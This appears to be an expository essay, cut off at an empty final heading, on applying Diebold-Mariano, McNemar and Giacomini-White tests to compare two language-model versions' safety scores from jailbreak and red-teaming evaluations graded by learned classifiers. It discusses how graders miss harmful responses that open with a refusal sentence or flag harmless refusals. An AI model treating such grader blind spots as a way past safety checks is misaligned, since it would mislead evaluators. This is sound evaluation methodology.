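# Diebold-Mariano and Giacomini-White tests for comparing the safety scores of two model versions graded by a learned classifier

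## Comparing two model versions with a learned safety grader

A safety evaluation of a language model estimates how often the model gives harmful responses to a set of prompts, many of which are requests that a safe model should decline. The evaluator runs the model on each prompt. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so each run yields one of many possible responses. A grader marks each response as harmful or harmless, and the evaluator reports the fraction marked harmful. If the prompts are attacks designed to get past the model's training, this fraction is usually called the attack success rate.

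Developers grade each new version of a model for safety, and the average score nearly always changes a little. Some of the change is due to chance in which prompts were chosen and which responses were sampled. Economists face a similar problem when they test whether one forecaster is more accurate than another, and two of their tests, the Diebold-Mariano test (1995) and the Giacomini-White test (2006), work fairly well for comparing model versions. The grader complicates the comparison because it is itself learned from data and makes mistakes.

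### How graders are made

Human grading is slow and expensive, so most evaluators use software instead. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its failures. Trained classifiers appeared in 39 of the papers, prompted language models in 35, simple searches for refusal phrases in 14 and human annotation in 13, often in combination.

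A fine-tuned classifier starts as a general language model. Its developers collect example responses, have people or a stronger model label each one as harmful or not, and adjust the model's parameters so its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The classifier then gives each new response a label, or a probability of harm that a threshold converts to a label. Wan and colleagues encountered Meta's Llama Guard more often than any other classifier.

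A prompted language model can grade responses without special training. The evaluator writes instructions, adds the response (and usually the request that led to it), and asks a general model such as GPT-4o for a verdict. The instructions in the reviewed papers ranged from a single line asking for a harm rating between 1 and 5 to rubrics with many rules. Someone still has to choose the wording and the cutoff, and these choices affect the results. On one set of 1-to-5 ratings, Wan and colleagues got an attack success rate of 4.6% with a cutoff of 3, and 1.3% when they counted only the top rating. An evaluator who tries several wordings on labelled examples and keeps the best one has in effect estimated the prompt from data, much as a classifier's developers estimate its parameters.

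Some graders mix the two approaches. OpenAI made its gpt-oss-safeguard models (*Technical Report*, 2025) by further training general models to reason from any written policy a developer supplies and label content accordingly.

Graders also check for different things. A search for refusal phrases counts every response without one as a success for the attacker. The HarmBench benchmark's classifier checks whether the response is a clear instance of the behaviour the prompt requested. OpenAI's Moderation tool scores the response without the request. A *frozen grader* is one whose parameters, prompt and threshold the evaluator fixes before the evaluation and keeps the same for both versions.

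### What developers report

System cards, the documents that developers publish about the safety of new models, show current practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, gives a harmless response rate, the share of prompts on which the response did not facilitate the requested harm. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic ran them on the bare model and again on its consumer site, claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Subtracting each harmless rate from 100% gives the share of prompts on which a model failed, in percent:

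| Setting | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare model | 3.06 ± 0.21 | 3.66 ± 0.16 | 5.33 ± 0.73 |
| With the site's system prompt | 0.46 ± 0.07 | 1.46 ± 0.14 | 0.47 ± 0.08 |

Bare Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of the prompts, and Opus 5, the release before it, failed on 3.66%. On claude.ai, the order reverses. So a "version" has to mean a model with its system prompt and settings, since a different system prompt can flip the sign of the difference in scores.

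Anthropic does not explain beside the table what the ± figures mean or whether a person or a model did the grading. For its methods, it refers readers to the earlier *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. If the two rates are independent, the gap of 1.67 points between the bare models is about 2.2 standard errors if each ± is one standard error, and about 4.4 if each ± is half the width of a 95% confidence interval. Either way, chance is a poor explanation for the difference in grades.

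It is harder to know whether the difference in harm is as large as the difference in scores. Anthropic describes its grading as "deliberately conservative". Most of the gap came from prompts about illegal substances, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Many of the flagged responses discouraged use. A looser grader would presumably have passed many of them, which would have narrowed the gap.

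OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), and it describes one regression, on hateful content in image inputs, as not statistically significant. In a separate post, OpenAI gives plain percentages for refusals on cyber jailbreak tests, 91.5% for Astra and 59% for Sol. OpenAI's evaluations page describes an "autograder" that scores outputs automatically in its standard tests of disallowed content.

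Evaluations that use a language model as judge typically report the average with no confidence interval, according to Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. An interval computed from the grades alone is better than none, but it covers only chance in the prompts and responses and leaves out the grader's mistakes.

Both developers caution that their evaluations change over time. OpenAI says the changes include policies, graders and datasets, and advises against comparing a new table with one in an old system card. Rerunning the old version alongside the new one, with the same prompts and grader, avoids this problem and produces the paired scores that tests of equal predictive ability need.

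The comparison also needs held-out prompts, which played no part in building or selecting either version, so that the prompts do not favour one side. OpenAI built its main benchmark around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it had attacker models write the jailbreak prompts to defeat past GPT models. It notes that older versions are expected to refuse less often on these jailbreaks. On prompts like these, version A is at a disadvantage, and B can score better even if the two are equally harmful on prompts in general. OpenAI did take half of the jailbreaks from an attacker that had produced none of its training data, which guards against version B having already trained on similar attacks.

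### Notation

Let A be the older version and B the newer one, and let $x_1, \dots, x_P$ be the $P$ evaluation prompts. On prompt $i$ the versions give responses $Y_i^A$ and $Y_i^B$. A frozen grader $g$, which learned from $R$ labelled examples, turns them into grades:

$$G_i^A = g(x_i, Y_i^A), \qquad G_i^B = g(x_i, Y_i^B).$$

A grade of 1 means that the grader flagged the response as harmful and 0 means that it did not. Some graders give a probability in between. The *paired difference* on prompt $i$ is

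$$D_i = G_i^B - G_i^A.$$

With yes-or-no grades, $D_i$ equals 1 when the grader flags only B's response, −1 when it flags only A's, and 0 when it gives both the same grade. The average of the $D_i$ is the share of B's responses that are flagged minus the share of A's, so a positive average means B looks worse. The *grade gap* is the expected value of $D_i$ over the prompts the evaluator might have drawn and the responses the versions might have given.

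In single-turn tests, the evaluator can pair the two versions by exact prompt. In a multi-turn test, a simulated user replies to whatever the model has just written, so A and B receive different text from the second turn on, and the evaluator can pair them only by scenario.

A statistical test checks the data for evidence against a null hypothesis, which is usually the claim that there is no difference. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of getting data at least as inconsistent with it as the observed data.

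### From forecasts to safety grades

Suppose that each quarter two forecasters predict the next quarter's inflation, and the statistics office later publishes the true figure. An economist picks a loss function, such as squared error, and subtracts one forecaster's loss from the other's to get the loss differential for each quarter. If the two forecasters are equally good, the loss differentials should average close to zero. The economist can use the Diebold-Mariano test to check whether the observed average is too far from zero to be explained by chance.

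The paired difference of two grades can take the place of the loss differential. The rest of the correspondence is looser.

| | Comparing forecasts | Comparing model versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | Period | Prompt |
| What each side supplies | A forecast | A response |
| Truth | The outcome, which arrives later | A human label, which usually never arrives |
| Loss | A known formula | The grade |
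| Estimated parameters | In the forecasts | In the grader |
| Difference | Loss differential | Paired difference |

The third row matters most for interpretation. A forecaster's loss compares the forecast with the observed outcome, but a safety evaluation usually has no later outcome to compare with. The grade itself serves as the loss, so any grading error is also an error in the loss.

The row on parameters matters most for the mathematics. Economic forecasts often come from regressions with coefficients estimated from past data, and much of the theory concerns how those estimates affect the test. The loss used to score the forecasts, such as squared error, has no coefficients to estimate. When comparing model versions, the evaluator can treat the billions of trained weights in A and B as given, because the question is about these two sets of weights as they stand. The estimated parameters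 that could disturb the test belong to the grader, which is part of the loss.

### Equal grades and equal harm

Write $H_i^A$ and $H_i^B$ for the labels that a human standard would assign to the two responses, again with 1 for harmful. The *harm gap* is the difference between the true rates of harmful responses, $E[H_i^B - H_i^A]$. There are then two null hypotheses to keep apart:

$$\text{zero grade gap: } E[G_i^B - G_i^A] = 0, \qquad \text{zero harm gap: } E[H_i^B - H_i^A] = 0.$$

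The harm gap is defined only relative to a labelling standard, and people can reasonably disagree about that standard. Wan and colleagues wrote theirs down before labelling. They counted a response to a request about weapons or hacking as harmful if it supplied the steps, even if the steps would not work. They counted a response to a request for fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly cause harm. Of the 76 papers in the review, 23 gave no definition of harm and 18 left the definition to the grading model. When the grader's verdict defines harm, there is no separate harm gap to test.

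Suppose that on every 1,000 prompts, A gives 50 harmful responses and B gives 80. The grader flags all of A's harmful responses but misses 30 of B's, because B often opens them with a sentence of refusal. It raises no false alarms on either version. The flagged share is 5% for both, so the grade gap is zero while the harm gap is 3 points. More prompts would not help, because they would only estimate the grade gap of zero more precisely. The reverse can also happen. Suppose both versions give 50 harmful responses and the grader flags them all, but it also flags 30 of B's refusals because of their wording. The harm gap is then zero and the grade gap is 3 points.

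Wan and colleagues found nearly the reverse case in real data. They ran an automated attack, GCG, against two generations of Meta's models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same 520 harmful requests for both. Eight graders then judged the same set of responses, and one of the researchers labelled all 1,040 by hand. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

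| Who graded | Llama-2 flagged | Llama-3 flagged | Difference, Llama-3 minus Llama-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels | 22 (4.2%) | 26 (5.0%) | +0.8 points |
| HarmBench classifier | 23 (4.4%) | 10 (1.9%) | −2.5 points |
| OpenAI Moderation | 18 (3.5%) | 40 (7.7%) | +4.2 points |

The newer model scores as safer with the HarmBench classifier but more dangerous with OpenAI Moderation. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 harmful responses, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that humans had labeled harmless, and 32 of those were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about making bombs or other weapons. The OpenAI Moderation result remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .03). The HarmBench result had a p-value of .03 before the correction and was not significant after it.

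One person's labels are a reference point and not the truth, as the researchers stress. The labels also cannot establish that the harm gap is zero. With only 48 harmful responses in all, a rough 95% interval for the gap, treating the two sets of responses as separate samples, runs from about −1.8 to +3.3 points. Both graders' differences still fall outside that range. The other six graders put the two models within a point of each other, in line with the labels. An evaluator who picked one of the eight graders at random would therefore probably have picked one that agreed with the labels, but she could not have told whether it did from its grades alone.

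## The Diebold-Mariano test on paired grades

The Diebold-Mariano test, when applied to paired grades, assesses only the difference in grades between the two model versions. A significant result is evidence about harm only if the evaluator also knows something about the grader's errors.

### The statistic and its assumption

Let $\bar D$ be the average of the $P$ paired differences. The test statistic is this average divided by its standard error:

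$$DM = \frac{\bar D}{\widehat{SE}(\bar D)}.$$

If the grade gap is zero and $P$ is large, the statistic is approximately standard normal, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, calls the test "almost embarrassingly" simple. It needs no theory of where the forecasts came from, only what he calls Assumption DM, which applies to the differences themselves. For paired grades it has three parts:

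$$E(D_i) = \mu, \qquad \mathrm{cov}(D_i, D_{i-\tau}) = \gamma(\tau), \qquad 0 < \mathrm{var}(D_i) < \infty \qquad \text{for every } i.$$

The expected difference is the same throughout the sequence, the covariance between two differences depends only on how far apart they are, and the variance is finite and above zero.

The assumption of a constant mean usually holds when the evaluator draws all prompts from one pool, because each prompt has the same expected difference before it is drawn, even though some prompts are harder than others. It can fail if something changes during the run, such as a provider updating a model under an unchanged name. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on harmful advice and had another language model classify their answers. Readings of the same unmodified model varied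 by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. An evaluator who runs A on Monday and B on Friday could mistake a shift like that for a difference between versions, so running both side by side is safer.

The variance of a grade between 0 and 1 is always finite, but it can be very close to zero, which causes a problem discussed later in this section.

In an example with 2,000 independent prompts, the grader flags only B's response on 30 and only A's on 14, and it gives both versions the same grade on the other 1,956. The average difference is $(30 - 14)/2000$, or 0.8 points. The squared difference is 1 on 44 prompts and 0 elsewhere, so the variance is $44/2000 - 0.008^2 \approx 0.022$ and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.022/2000}$, about 0.33 points. That gives $z \approx 2.4$, a two-sided p-value of 0.016 and a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 1.45 points.

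The calculation does not use the number of prompts on which the grader flagged both versions. Suppose there were 86. Then A's flagged rate is 5.0% and B's is 5.8%, and an evaluator who had only these two rates and treated them as independent samples would get a standard error of 0.71 points and a $z$ of 1.1. Pairing helps because the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts, and subtracting their grades removes this shared variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes this as a free reduction in variance and recommends publishing paired standard errors whenever a report compares models. In 40 comparisons among five open models, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

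### Yes-or-no grades and McNemar's test

Statisticians have had a test for yes-or-no data on matched pairs since 1947. McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, here the prompts on which the two versions get different grades. Let $b$ be the number flagged only for B and $c$ the number flagged only for A. The two statistics are

$$z_{\text{McNemar}} = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}, \qquad DM = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/P}}.$$

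The Diebold-Mariano statistic differs from McNemar's $z$ only in the small term subtracted under the root, which comes from measuring the variance around the observed average instead of zero. In the worked case, the Diebold-Mariano statistic is 2.416 and McNemar's $z$ is 2.412.

McNemar's test also has an exact form that needs no normal approximation. If the grade gap is zero and the prompts are independent, each discordant pair is equally likely to go against A or B. The chance that 44 fair coin tosses split 30 to 14 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 0.023.

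The choice between the exact test and the approximation rarely matters when there are plenty of discordant pairs. Kotawala simulated five variants with 500 questions each, and all had false-alarm rates close to the intended 5%. The exact test detected a real difference 76% of the time, compared with 79% for the approximation. Their p-values can fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold when a result is close to it. On 10,042 questions from a commonsense benchmark, a gap of 0.46 points between two open models had a p-value of 0.049 by the approximation and 0.054 by the exact test. However, the simulated models answered between 50% and 90% of questions correctly, which produces many more discordant pairs than a safety test in which the grader flags one response in fifty.

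### Correlation over time

Economists usually cannot treat their loss differentials as independent. If a forecaster predicts inflation a year ahead every quarter, an unforeseen oil shock spoils four forecasts in a row, because all four were made before it hit. Neighbouring errors are then correlated, so 40 quarters contain less information than 40 independent observations.

The *long-run variance* allows for this by adding the covariances between neighbours to the ordinary variance. For forecasts made $h$ periods ahead, Diebold and Mariano proposed

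$$\hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j,$$

where $\hat\gamma_j$ is the estimated covariance between differences $j$ periods apart. The sum stops at $h-1$ because the errors of good forecasts made $h$ periods ahead overlap no further than that. The standard error is $\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/P}$.

In short series this estimate tends to be too small. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold therefore proposed in 1997 to multiply the statistic by

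$$\sqrt{\frac{P+1-2h+h(h-1)/P}{P}}$$

and to compare the result with Student's t distribution with $P-1$ degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal. With 16 forecasts made six periods ahead, the factor is 0.66. The estimate can fail outright in samples this small. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated the same setting and got a negative variance about 20% of the time, and over 40% of the time with eight forecasts.

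Little of this carries over to a safety evaluation. For 2,000 prompts and $h=1$, the correction factor is 0.9997, so it barely changes the test statistic. The long-run variance has a more basic problem, since prompts have no time order. Shuffling the file changes the estimated covariances between neighbouring prompts, even though the model versions are the same. The prompts may still be related to one another, but the evaluator has to identify those relations from something other than their order.

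### Prompts that share a source

People who build safety benchmarks often write a few templates and fill each with many topics, translate one request into several languages, or wrap it in a series of jailbreaks. If version B has learned to resist one jailbreak template, it will probably do better on all the prompts made from it, so twenty such prompts are closer to one independent observation than to twenty.

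*Clustered standard errors* handle this. The evaluator adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

$$\widehat{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{P}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (D_i - \bar D)\Big)^2 }.$$

The clustered standard error is larger than the ordinary one when differences in the same cluster tend to deviate from the mean in the same direction, because their deviations add up, and about equal to it when they are unrelated, because the deviations mostly cancel. Like the long-run variance, it accounts for correlation between the differences, but for prompts in the same cluster rather than observations close in time. Diebold notes that one can compute his statistic by regressing the differences on a constant with robust standard errors. For prompts, one can run the same regression with clustered standard errors.

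If all clusters have $m$ prompts and any two differences within a cluster have correlation $\rho$, the variance is multiplied by the *design effect*, $1+(m-1)\rho$. Suppose the 2,000 prompts of the worked case came from 100 templates with 20 prompts each, and $\rho$ is 0.1. The design effect is then $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$, so the standard error rises by a factor of 1.7, $z$ falls from 2.4 to 1.4, and the p-value rises from 0.016 to about 0.16. The 2,000 prompts give only as much precision as about 690 independent ones. A correlation as small as 0.1 is therefore enough to make the difference statistically insignificant. McNemar's test has the same problem because it also assumes independent prompts.

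Only the correlation between paired differences matters, because subtraction removes any difficulty a template poses equally to both versions. Miller found that clustering made the standard error of a single model's score about three times as large on DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, but the increase could be much smaller for a difference between two models. Kotawala measured the correlation for differences among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects. The median correlation within a subject was 0.001. For the models ranked fourth and fifth it was 0.036, because their gap came largely from particular subjects. With about 860 questions per subject, this gave a design effect of 31.5, which raised the number of questions needed to establish the gap from 432 to 13,621.

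Safety regressions can be just as uneven: Fable 5.1's was mostly on prompts about illegal substances.

Whether policy areas count as clusters depends on what would change if the evaluator built the test again. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, illustrates this with 500 mathematics problems sorted into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each simulated test drew its problems from 12 of the combinations, 95% intervals that assumed independence covered the true score 58% of the time, compared with 99% when every test had the same mix. So if an evaluator always includes the same 16 policy areas in the same proportions, the areas are a fixed part of the design. The clusters are the templates within them, which are a sample of the templates someone might have written. In a test with long conversations, all the graded turns of one conversation belong in the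 same cluster.

Some safety researchers already keep variants of the same prompt together when they compute intervals. For two of his three sets of questions, Kaplan had a language model write six paraphrases of each question, and he computed intervals by resampling whole questions. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports attack success rates with intervals computed by resampling the original harmful requests, each with all its translations and templates.

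Resampling needs a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu drew 100 problems from only 10 templates of a mathematics benchmark, and intervals from resampling the templates covered the true score 85% of the time. With 40 programming tasks from two code repositories, coverage was 53%, and with a single repository it was zero, since there was nothing to resample. An evaluator with few clusters can instead estimate $\rho$ from earlier evaluations and widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. In Qiu's tests on average scores of single models, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. An evaluator comparing two versions would have to estimate $\rho$ from earlier paired differences.

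Some differences are too large for clustering to matter. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) compares generations of models on attacks against coding agents. Of 719 combinations of a task and the software that runs the agent, 227 led to a compromise with Claude Opus 4.6 but never with Opus 4.8, and 7 led to a compromise with Opus 4.8 but never with Opus 4.6. McNemar's $z$ is about 14. The combinations share tasks and are surely correlated, but the result would remain significant unless the design effect exceeded 50.

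### Versions that rarely differ

Many updates are small and may change the grade on only a handful of prompts. The variance of the paired difference is then close to zero, and the normal approximation becomes unreliable however many prompts there are, because its accuracy depends on the number of discordant pairs.

Suppose that on 2,000 prompts the grader flags only B's response four times and never flags only A's. The Diebold-Mariano statistic is 2.0, with a p-value of 0.045. But if each of the four flags were equally likely to fall on either version, all four would fall on the same version one time in eight, so the exact p-value is 0.125. Resampling the prompts has the same problem as the Diebold-Mariano test. About 98% of the resamples contain at least one of the four prompts and none contains a prompt that favours B, so the usual 95% bootstrap interval also excludes zero. The exact test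 can give a two-sided p-value below 5% only if the grader flags just one of the two responses on at least six prompts.

If there are no discordant pairs, the statistic is zero divided by zero and the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that the interval also has zero width when a model answers every question correctly. They advise against the normal approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 92.5% of the time. A safety test with 2,000 prompts but only ten discordant pairs also counts as small, because the accuracy of the approximation depends on the number of discordant pairs.

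Finding no discordant pairs still limits how large the grade gap could be. If the true share of prompts on which the two versions' grades differ were above 0.15%, the chance of seeing none among 2,000 independent prompts would be below 5%. The grade gap cannot be larger than that share, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that it is at most 0.15 percentage points in either direction.

A similar problem arises in forecasting. Suppose one economist predicts inflation from past inflation, and another adds the unemployment rate to the same model. The first model is *nested* in the second. If unemployment has no predictive value, its estimated coefficient shrinks towards zero as the data grow, and the two forecasts become the same. The average loss differential and its standard error both go to zero, and their ratio depends on which shrinks faster. The same can happen with *overlapping* models,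 where each has some predictors the other lacks but only the shared ones are useful. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, explain that the Diebold-Mariano statistic may then have a non-normal distribution or converge to zero.

Their remedy is to add noise on purpose. In the notation used here, the statistic becomes

$$DM(\eta) = \frac{\frac{1}{\sqrt P}\sum_i D_i + \eta\,\frac{1}{\sqrt P}\sum_i e_i}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2 + \eta^2\,\frac{1}{P}\sum_i e_i^2}},$$

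where the $e_i$ are independent standard normal draws from a computer and $\eta$ is a small positive number that shrinks as the samples grow. If the forecasts really differ, $\hat\omega^2$ is much larger than the added term and the noise hardly matters. If they are nearly identical, the noise dominates both the top and the bottom, and the ratio is close to standard normal by construction. The test then rejects about 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true, whether or not the models overlap.

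This is an elegant fix for forecasting, but evaluators with yes-or-no grades have little need for it. The exact test already handles rare disagreements between versions on independent prompts. It also gives every analyst the same answer, whereas two analysts with different random draws could reach different verdicts from the same grades. Corradi and colleagues also choose $\eta$ using derivatives of the loss used to fit the forecasting models, and nobody fits A or B to the evaluation prompts. The method might be more useful with a grader that gives probabilities, where nearly every prompt has a tiny non-zero difference and there are no discordant pairs to count, but an evaluator would still need another way to choose $\eta$.

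### Several responses to each prompt

A language model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. An evaluator who samples one response per prompt picks up this randomness along with the differences between prompts. With $K$ responses per version, she can average the grades on each prompt and take the difference of the averages as $D_i$. Miller gives the variance of the overall average as

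$$\mathrm{var}(\bar D) = \frac{1}{P}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right).$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the expected difference across prompts, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average variances across responses to the same prompt. This $\omega^2$ is different from the long-run variance above. Increasing $K$ shrinks only the contribution from $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$. The unit of analysis is still the prompt, so an evaluator who treats ten responses to each of 2,000 prompts as 20,000 independent observations will get a standard error that is too small.

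How much repetition helps depends on the source of the randomness. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts for many pairs of models and found that the variation between responses was typically larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing alone gave a standard error of about 4 points, while pairing with averaging gave 1 to 2 points. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, but Kaplan's results on safety are similar. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, and between 2% and 16% of the variability came from the classifier. The classifier's share comes from grading the same replies twice, so it includes the classifier's inconsistency but not the mistakes it makes every time.

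When harms are rare, repeating each prompt reduces the variance a great deal if the harmful responses are spread thinly over many prompts, each with a small chance of producing one. At the other extreme, the harmful responses come from a few prompts on which the version fails every time, and repetition hardly reduces the variance.

Miller advises against removing the noise by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the responses are, because this changes the model's behaviour. The evaluator would get a precise estimate, but for a temperature that users may never see.

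Repeated sampling also provides a check on the whole procedure. Kaplan had every model answer every question twice and compared the two sets of answers, which differ only by chance. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, matching the 5% expected if the standard errors are sound.

### Showing that a new version is no worse

Developers often want to say that a new version is no worse than the old one, but a non-significant test result does not support that claim. On Kaplan's smallest question set, which had 35 harmful requests, an unmodified model refused 87% of requests, and the same model refused 79% after fine-tuning on correct medical advice. This 8-point difference was not significant, but tests on this set could reliably detect only changes of 11 points or more, and in some comparisons only changes of 23. Kaplan defines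 the *minimum detectable drift* as the change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors.

*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares neural networks with the simple forecast that tomorrow's stock index will equal today's. The networks did slightly worse over 966 trading days, but the Diebold-Mariano test did not reject equal accuracy. The authors conclude that the test lacked the power to find a meaningful difference, not that the forecasts are equally good.

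A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the new version. The evaluator chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest increase she would tolerate, before seeing the grades. The null hypothesis is that the grade gap is at least $\delta$. She rejects it, and concludes that B is worse by less than the margin, if

$$\bar D + 1.645 \times \widehat{SE}(\bar D) < \delta,$$

where 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% test. In the worked case with independent prompts, the left side is 0.8 + 0.54, or about 1.3 points. With a margin of 1 point B fails the test, and the ordinary test has already found it significantly worse. With the 100 templates the standard error is larger and the left side is about 1.7 points. Now the evaluator can show neither that B is worse nor that it is acceptably close to A, and the honest report is that the test was too small. With a very large set of prompts the opposite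 can happen: a gap of 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.1 is both significantly above zero and safely below the margin.

To plan such a test, one can adapt Miller's sample-size formula to a one-sided margin. If the true grade gap is zero and the paired difference has variance $\sigma_D^2$, the evaluator needs

$$P = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

independent prompts. Take a margin of 1 point, a variance of 0.022 as in the worked case, a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success. Then $P = (1.645+0.842)^2 \times 0.022 / 0.01^2$, about 1,360. The other conditions can raise this quickly. A design effect of 2.9 brings it to about 3,900 prompts. If B is truly worse by half a point, only half the margin is left and the number quadruples to about 5,400, even with independent prompts. Sampling more responses works in the other direction: if half of the variance comes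 from randomness in the responses, five responses per prompt reduce 1,360 prompts to about 820, at the cost of running each version three times as often.

The margin is a judgement about risk and cannot be derived statistically. An increase of one percentage point is modest when A's flagged rate is 20%, but it doubles the rate when A's is 1%. The margin also applies to the difference in grades, so if the grader misses some of B's harmful responses, B can pass the test and still be more harmful than the margin allows.

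### Many harm categories

An average score can hide a regression. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change after harmful fine-tuning, although two of the seven shifted clearly. Testing categories separately makes sense, but each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. With 16 independent categories and no real differences, there is a 56% chance that at least one test is significant at the 5% level.

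The simplest correction, due to Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each category needs a p-value of about 0.003 or less. The worked case, with a p-value of 0.02, would no longer be significant. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/16, the next with 0.05/15, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the categories that the evaluator reports as different, which suits a first screening. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies these corrections to every comparison in the evaluation.

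A Bonferroni correction reduces the test's power. By the two-sided form of the formula above, correcting for 16 categories raises the number of prompts needed in each by about 84%. This is a concern in a safety evaluation, where a missed regression may do more harm than a false alarm. An alternative is to use the lenient threshold first and then retest the suspicious categories on new prompts. Kaplan did this with the two behaviours that had shifted, and one of them dropped 12 points on newly written questions, compared with 18 in the first run. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick a category because it looked bad.

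To claim non-inferiority in all 16 categories, a developer needs B to pass all 16 tests. This requires no correction for multiple testing, because a category whose true gap exceeds the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing. But if each test has an 80% chance of success and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all of them is under 3%, even when the versions are identical. To raise that chance to 80%, the developer would need about 3,250 prompts in each category, or 52,000 in total. Few developers will run a test that large, so most will have to accept wider margins in individual categories or make a claim about the average instead.

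To compare three or more versions, an analyst can use a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests whether any of the versions differ. For two versions, its test statistic is the square of the paired statistic (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026).

### Comparing forecasts and comparing models

Diebold wrote his retrospective partly to complain about how economists use the test. He and Mariano had designed it to compare forecasts, which might come from a survey, a market or a company's proprietary formula, but many economists use it to compare models. They split their data, estimate two models on the first part, produce artificial forecasts for the second and test the difference in losses. Diebold considers this mostly a mistake. If the question is which model describes the economy better, the best methods use all the data, and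 splitting the sample throws information away. It also brings back complications that the test had avoided, because the statistic's distribution now depends on how the economist estimated the models and whether one is nested in the other.

In *Comment*, one of several replies the journal printed with the article in 2015, Hansen and Timmermann defend out-of-sample tests as a safeguard against data mining, the practice of trying many models and reporting the one that looks best. They simulated a variable that was pure noise and searched for predictors among useless candidates. When they fitted and judged models on the same data, the chance of finding one that beat the true model by a "significant" margin exceeded 70% with 25 candidates. Out of sample the chance was far lower, and with four-predictor models a researcher had to try 4,845 to reach even 5%. Hansen and Timmermann grant that out-of-sample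 testing is a weak way to learn about a model's parameters, but they think it is a good way to learn how well the model forecasts. They also admit that researchers can mine the choice of where to split the data.

An evaluator comparing two fixed versions is in the kind of situation where Diebold approves of using the test. She has two sets of responses and doesn't need to know how either developer trained its model, because Assumption DM concerns only the paired differences. Holding out prompts wastes no data, because she has no full-sample alternative. She can't infer much about how often a model helps someone build a weapon from how well it fits its training text. Estimated parameters complicate the test only through the grader, whose parameters were estimated from data.

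Diebold's distinction also limits what she can conclude. If she cared only about these particular responses, she would not need a test, since B's flagged rate on them is 0.8 points higher. The test lets her generalize to other prompts from the same source and other responses from the same two versions, but not to the training methods that produced those versions. A developer who wants to know whether a new training recipe makes models safer needs to train several models with each recipe, because a second run of the same recipe might have given a different result. Kaplan repeated some of the fine-tuning with another random seed, and the results agreed within their intervals, which is reassuring for those recipes and models.

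Hansen and Timmermann's argument applies to how developers choose a version to release. Suppose a developer has 20 candidates, all exactly as harmful as A, and tests each against A on the same held-out prompts. Each has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly safer. If the tests were independent, at least one candidate would appear significantly safer about 40% of the time. The tests share A's responses, so the true figure is somewhat different, but the winner's p-value is misleading either way. Held-out prompts protect against this only until the developer uses them to choose a version. Comparing that version with A then requires new prompts.

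## The Giacomini-White test and conditioning on a frozen grader

The Diebold-Mariano test uses only the average paired difference, so it can miss a regression in one harm category that is offset by an improvement in another. Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White designed a test that can detect this. They also dealt with estimated parameters by stating the hypothesis about the estimates one actually has, which suits graders well.

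### Two changes to the null hypothesis

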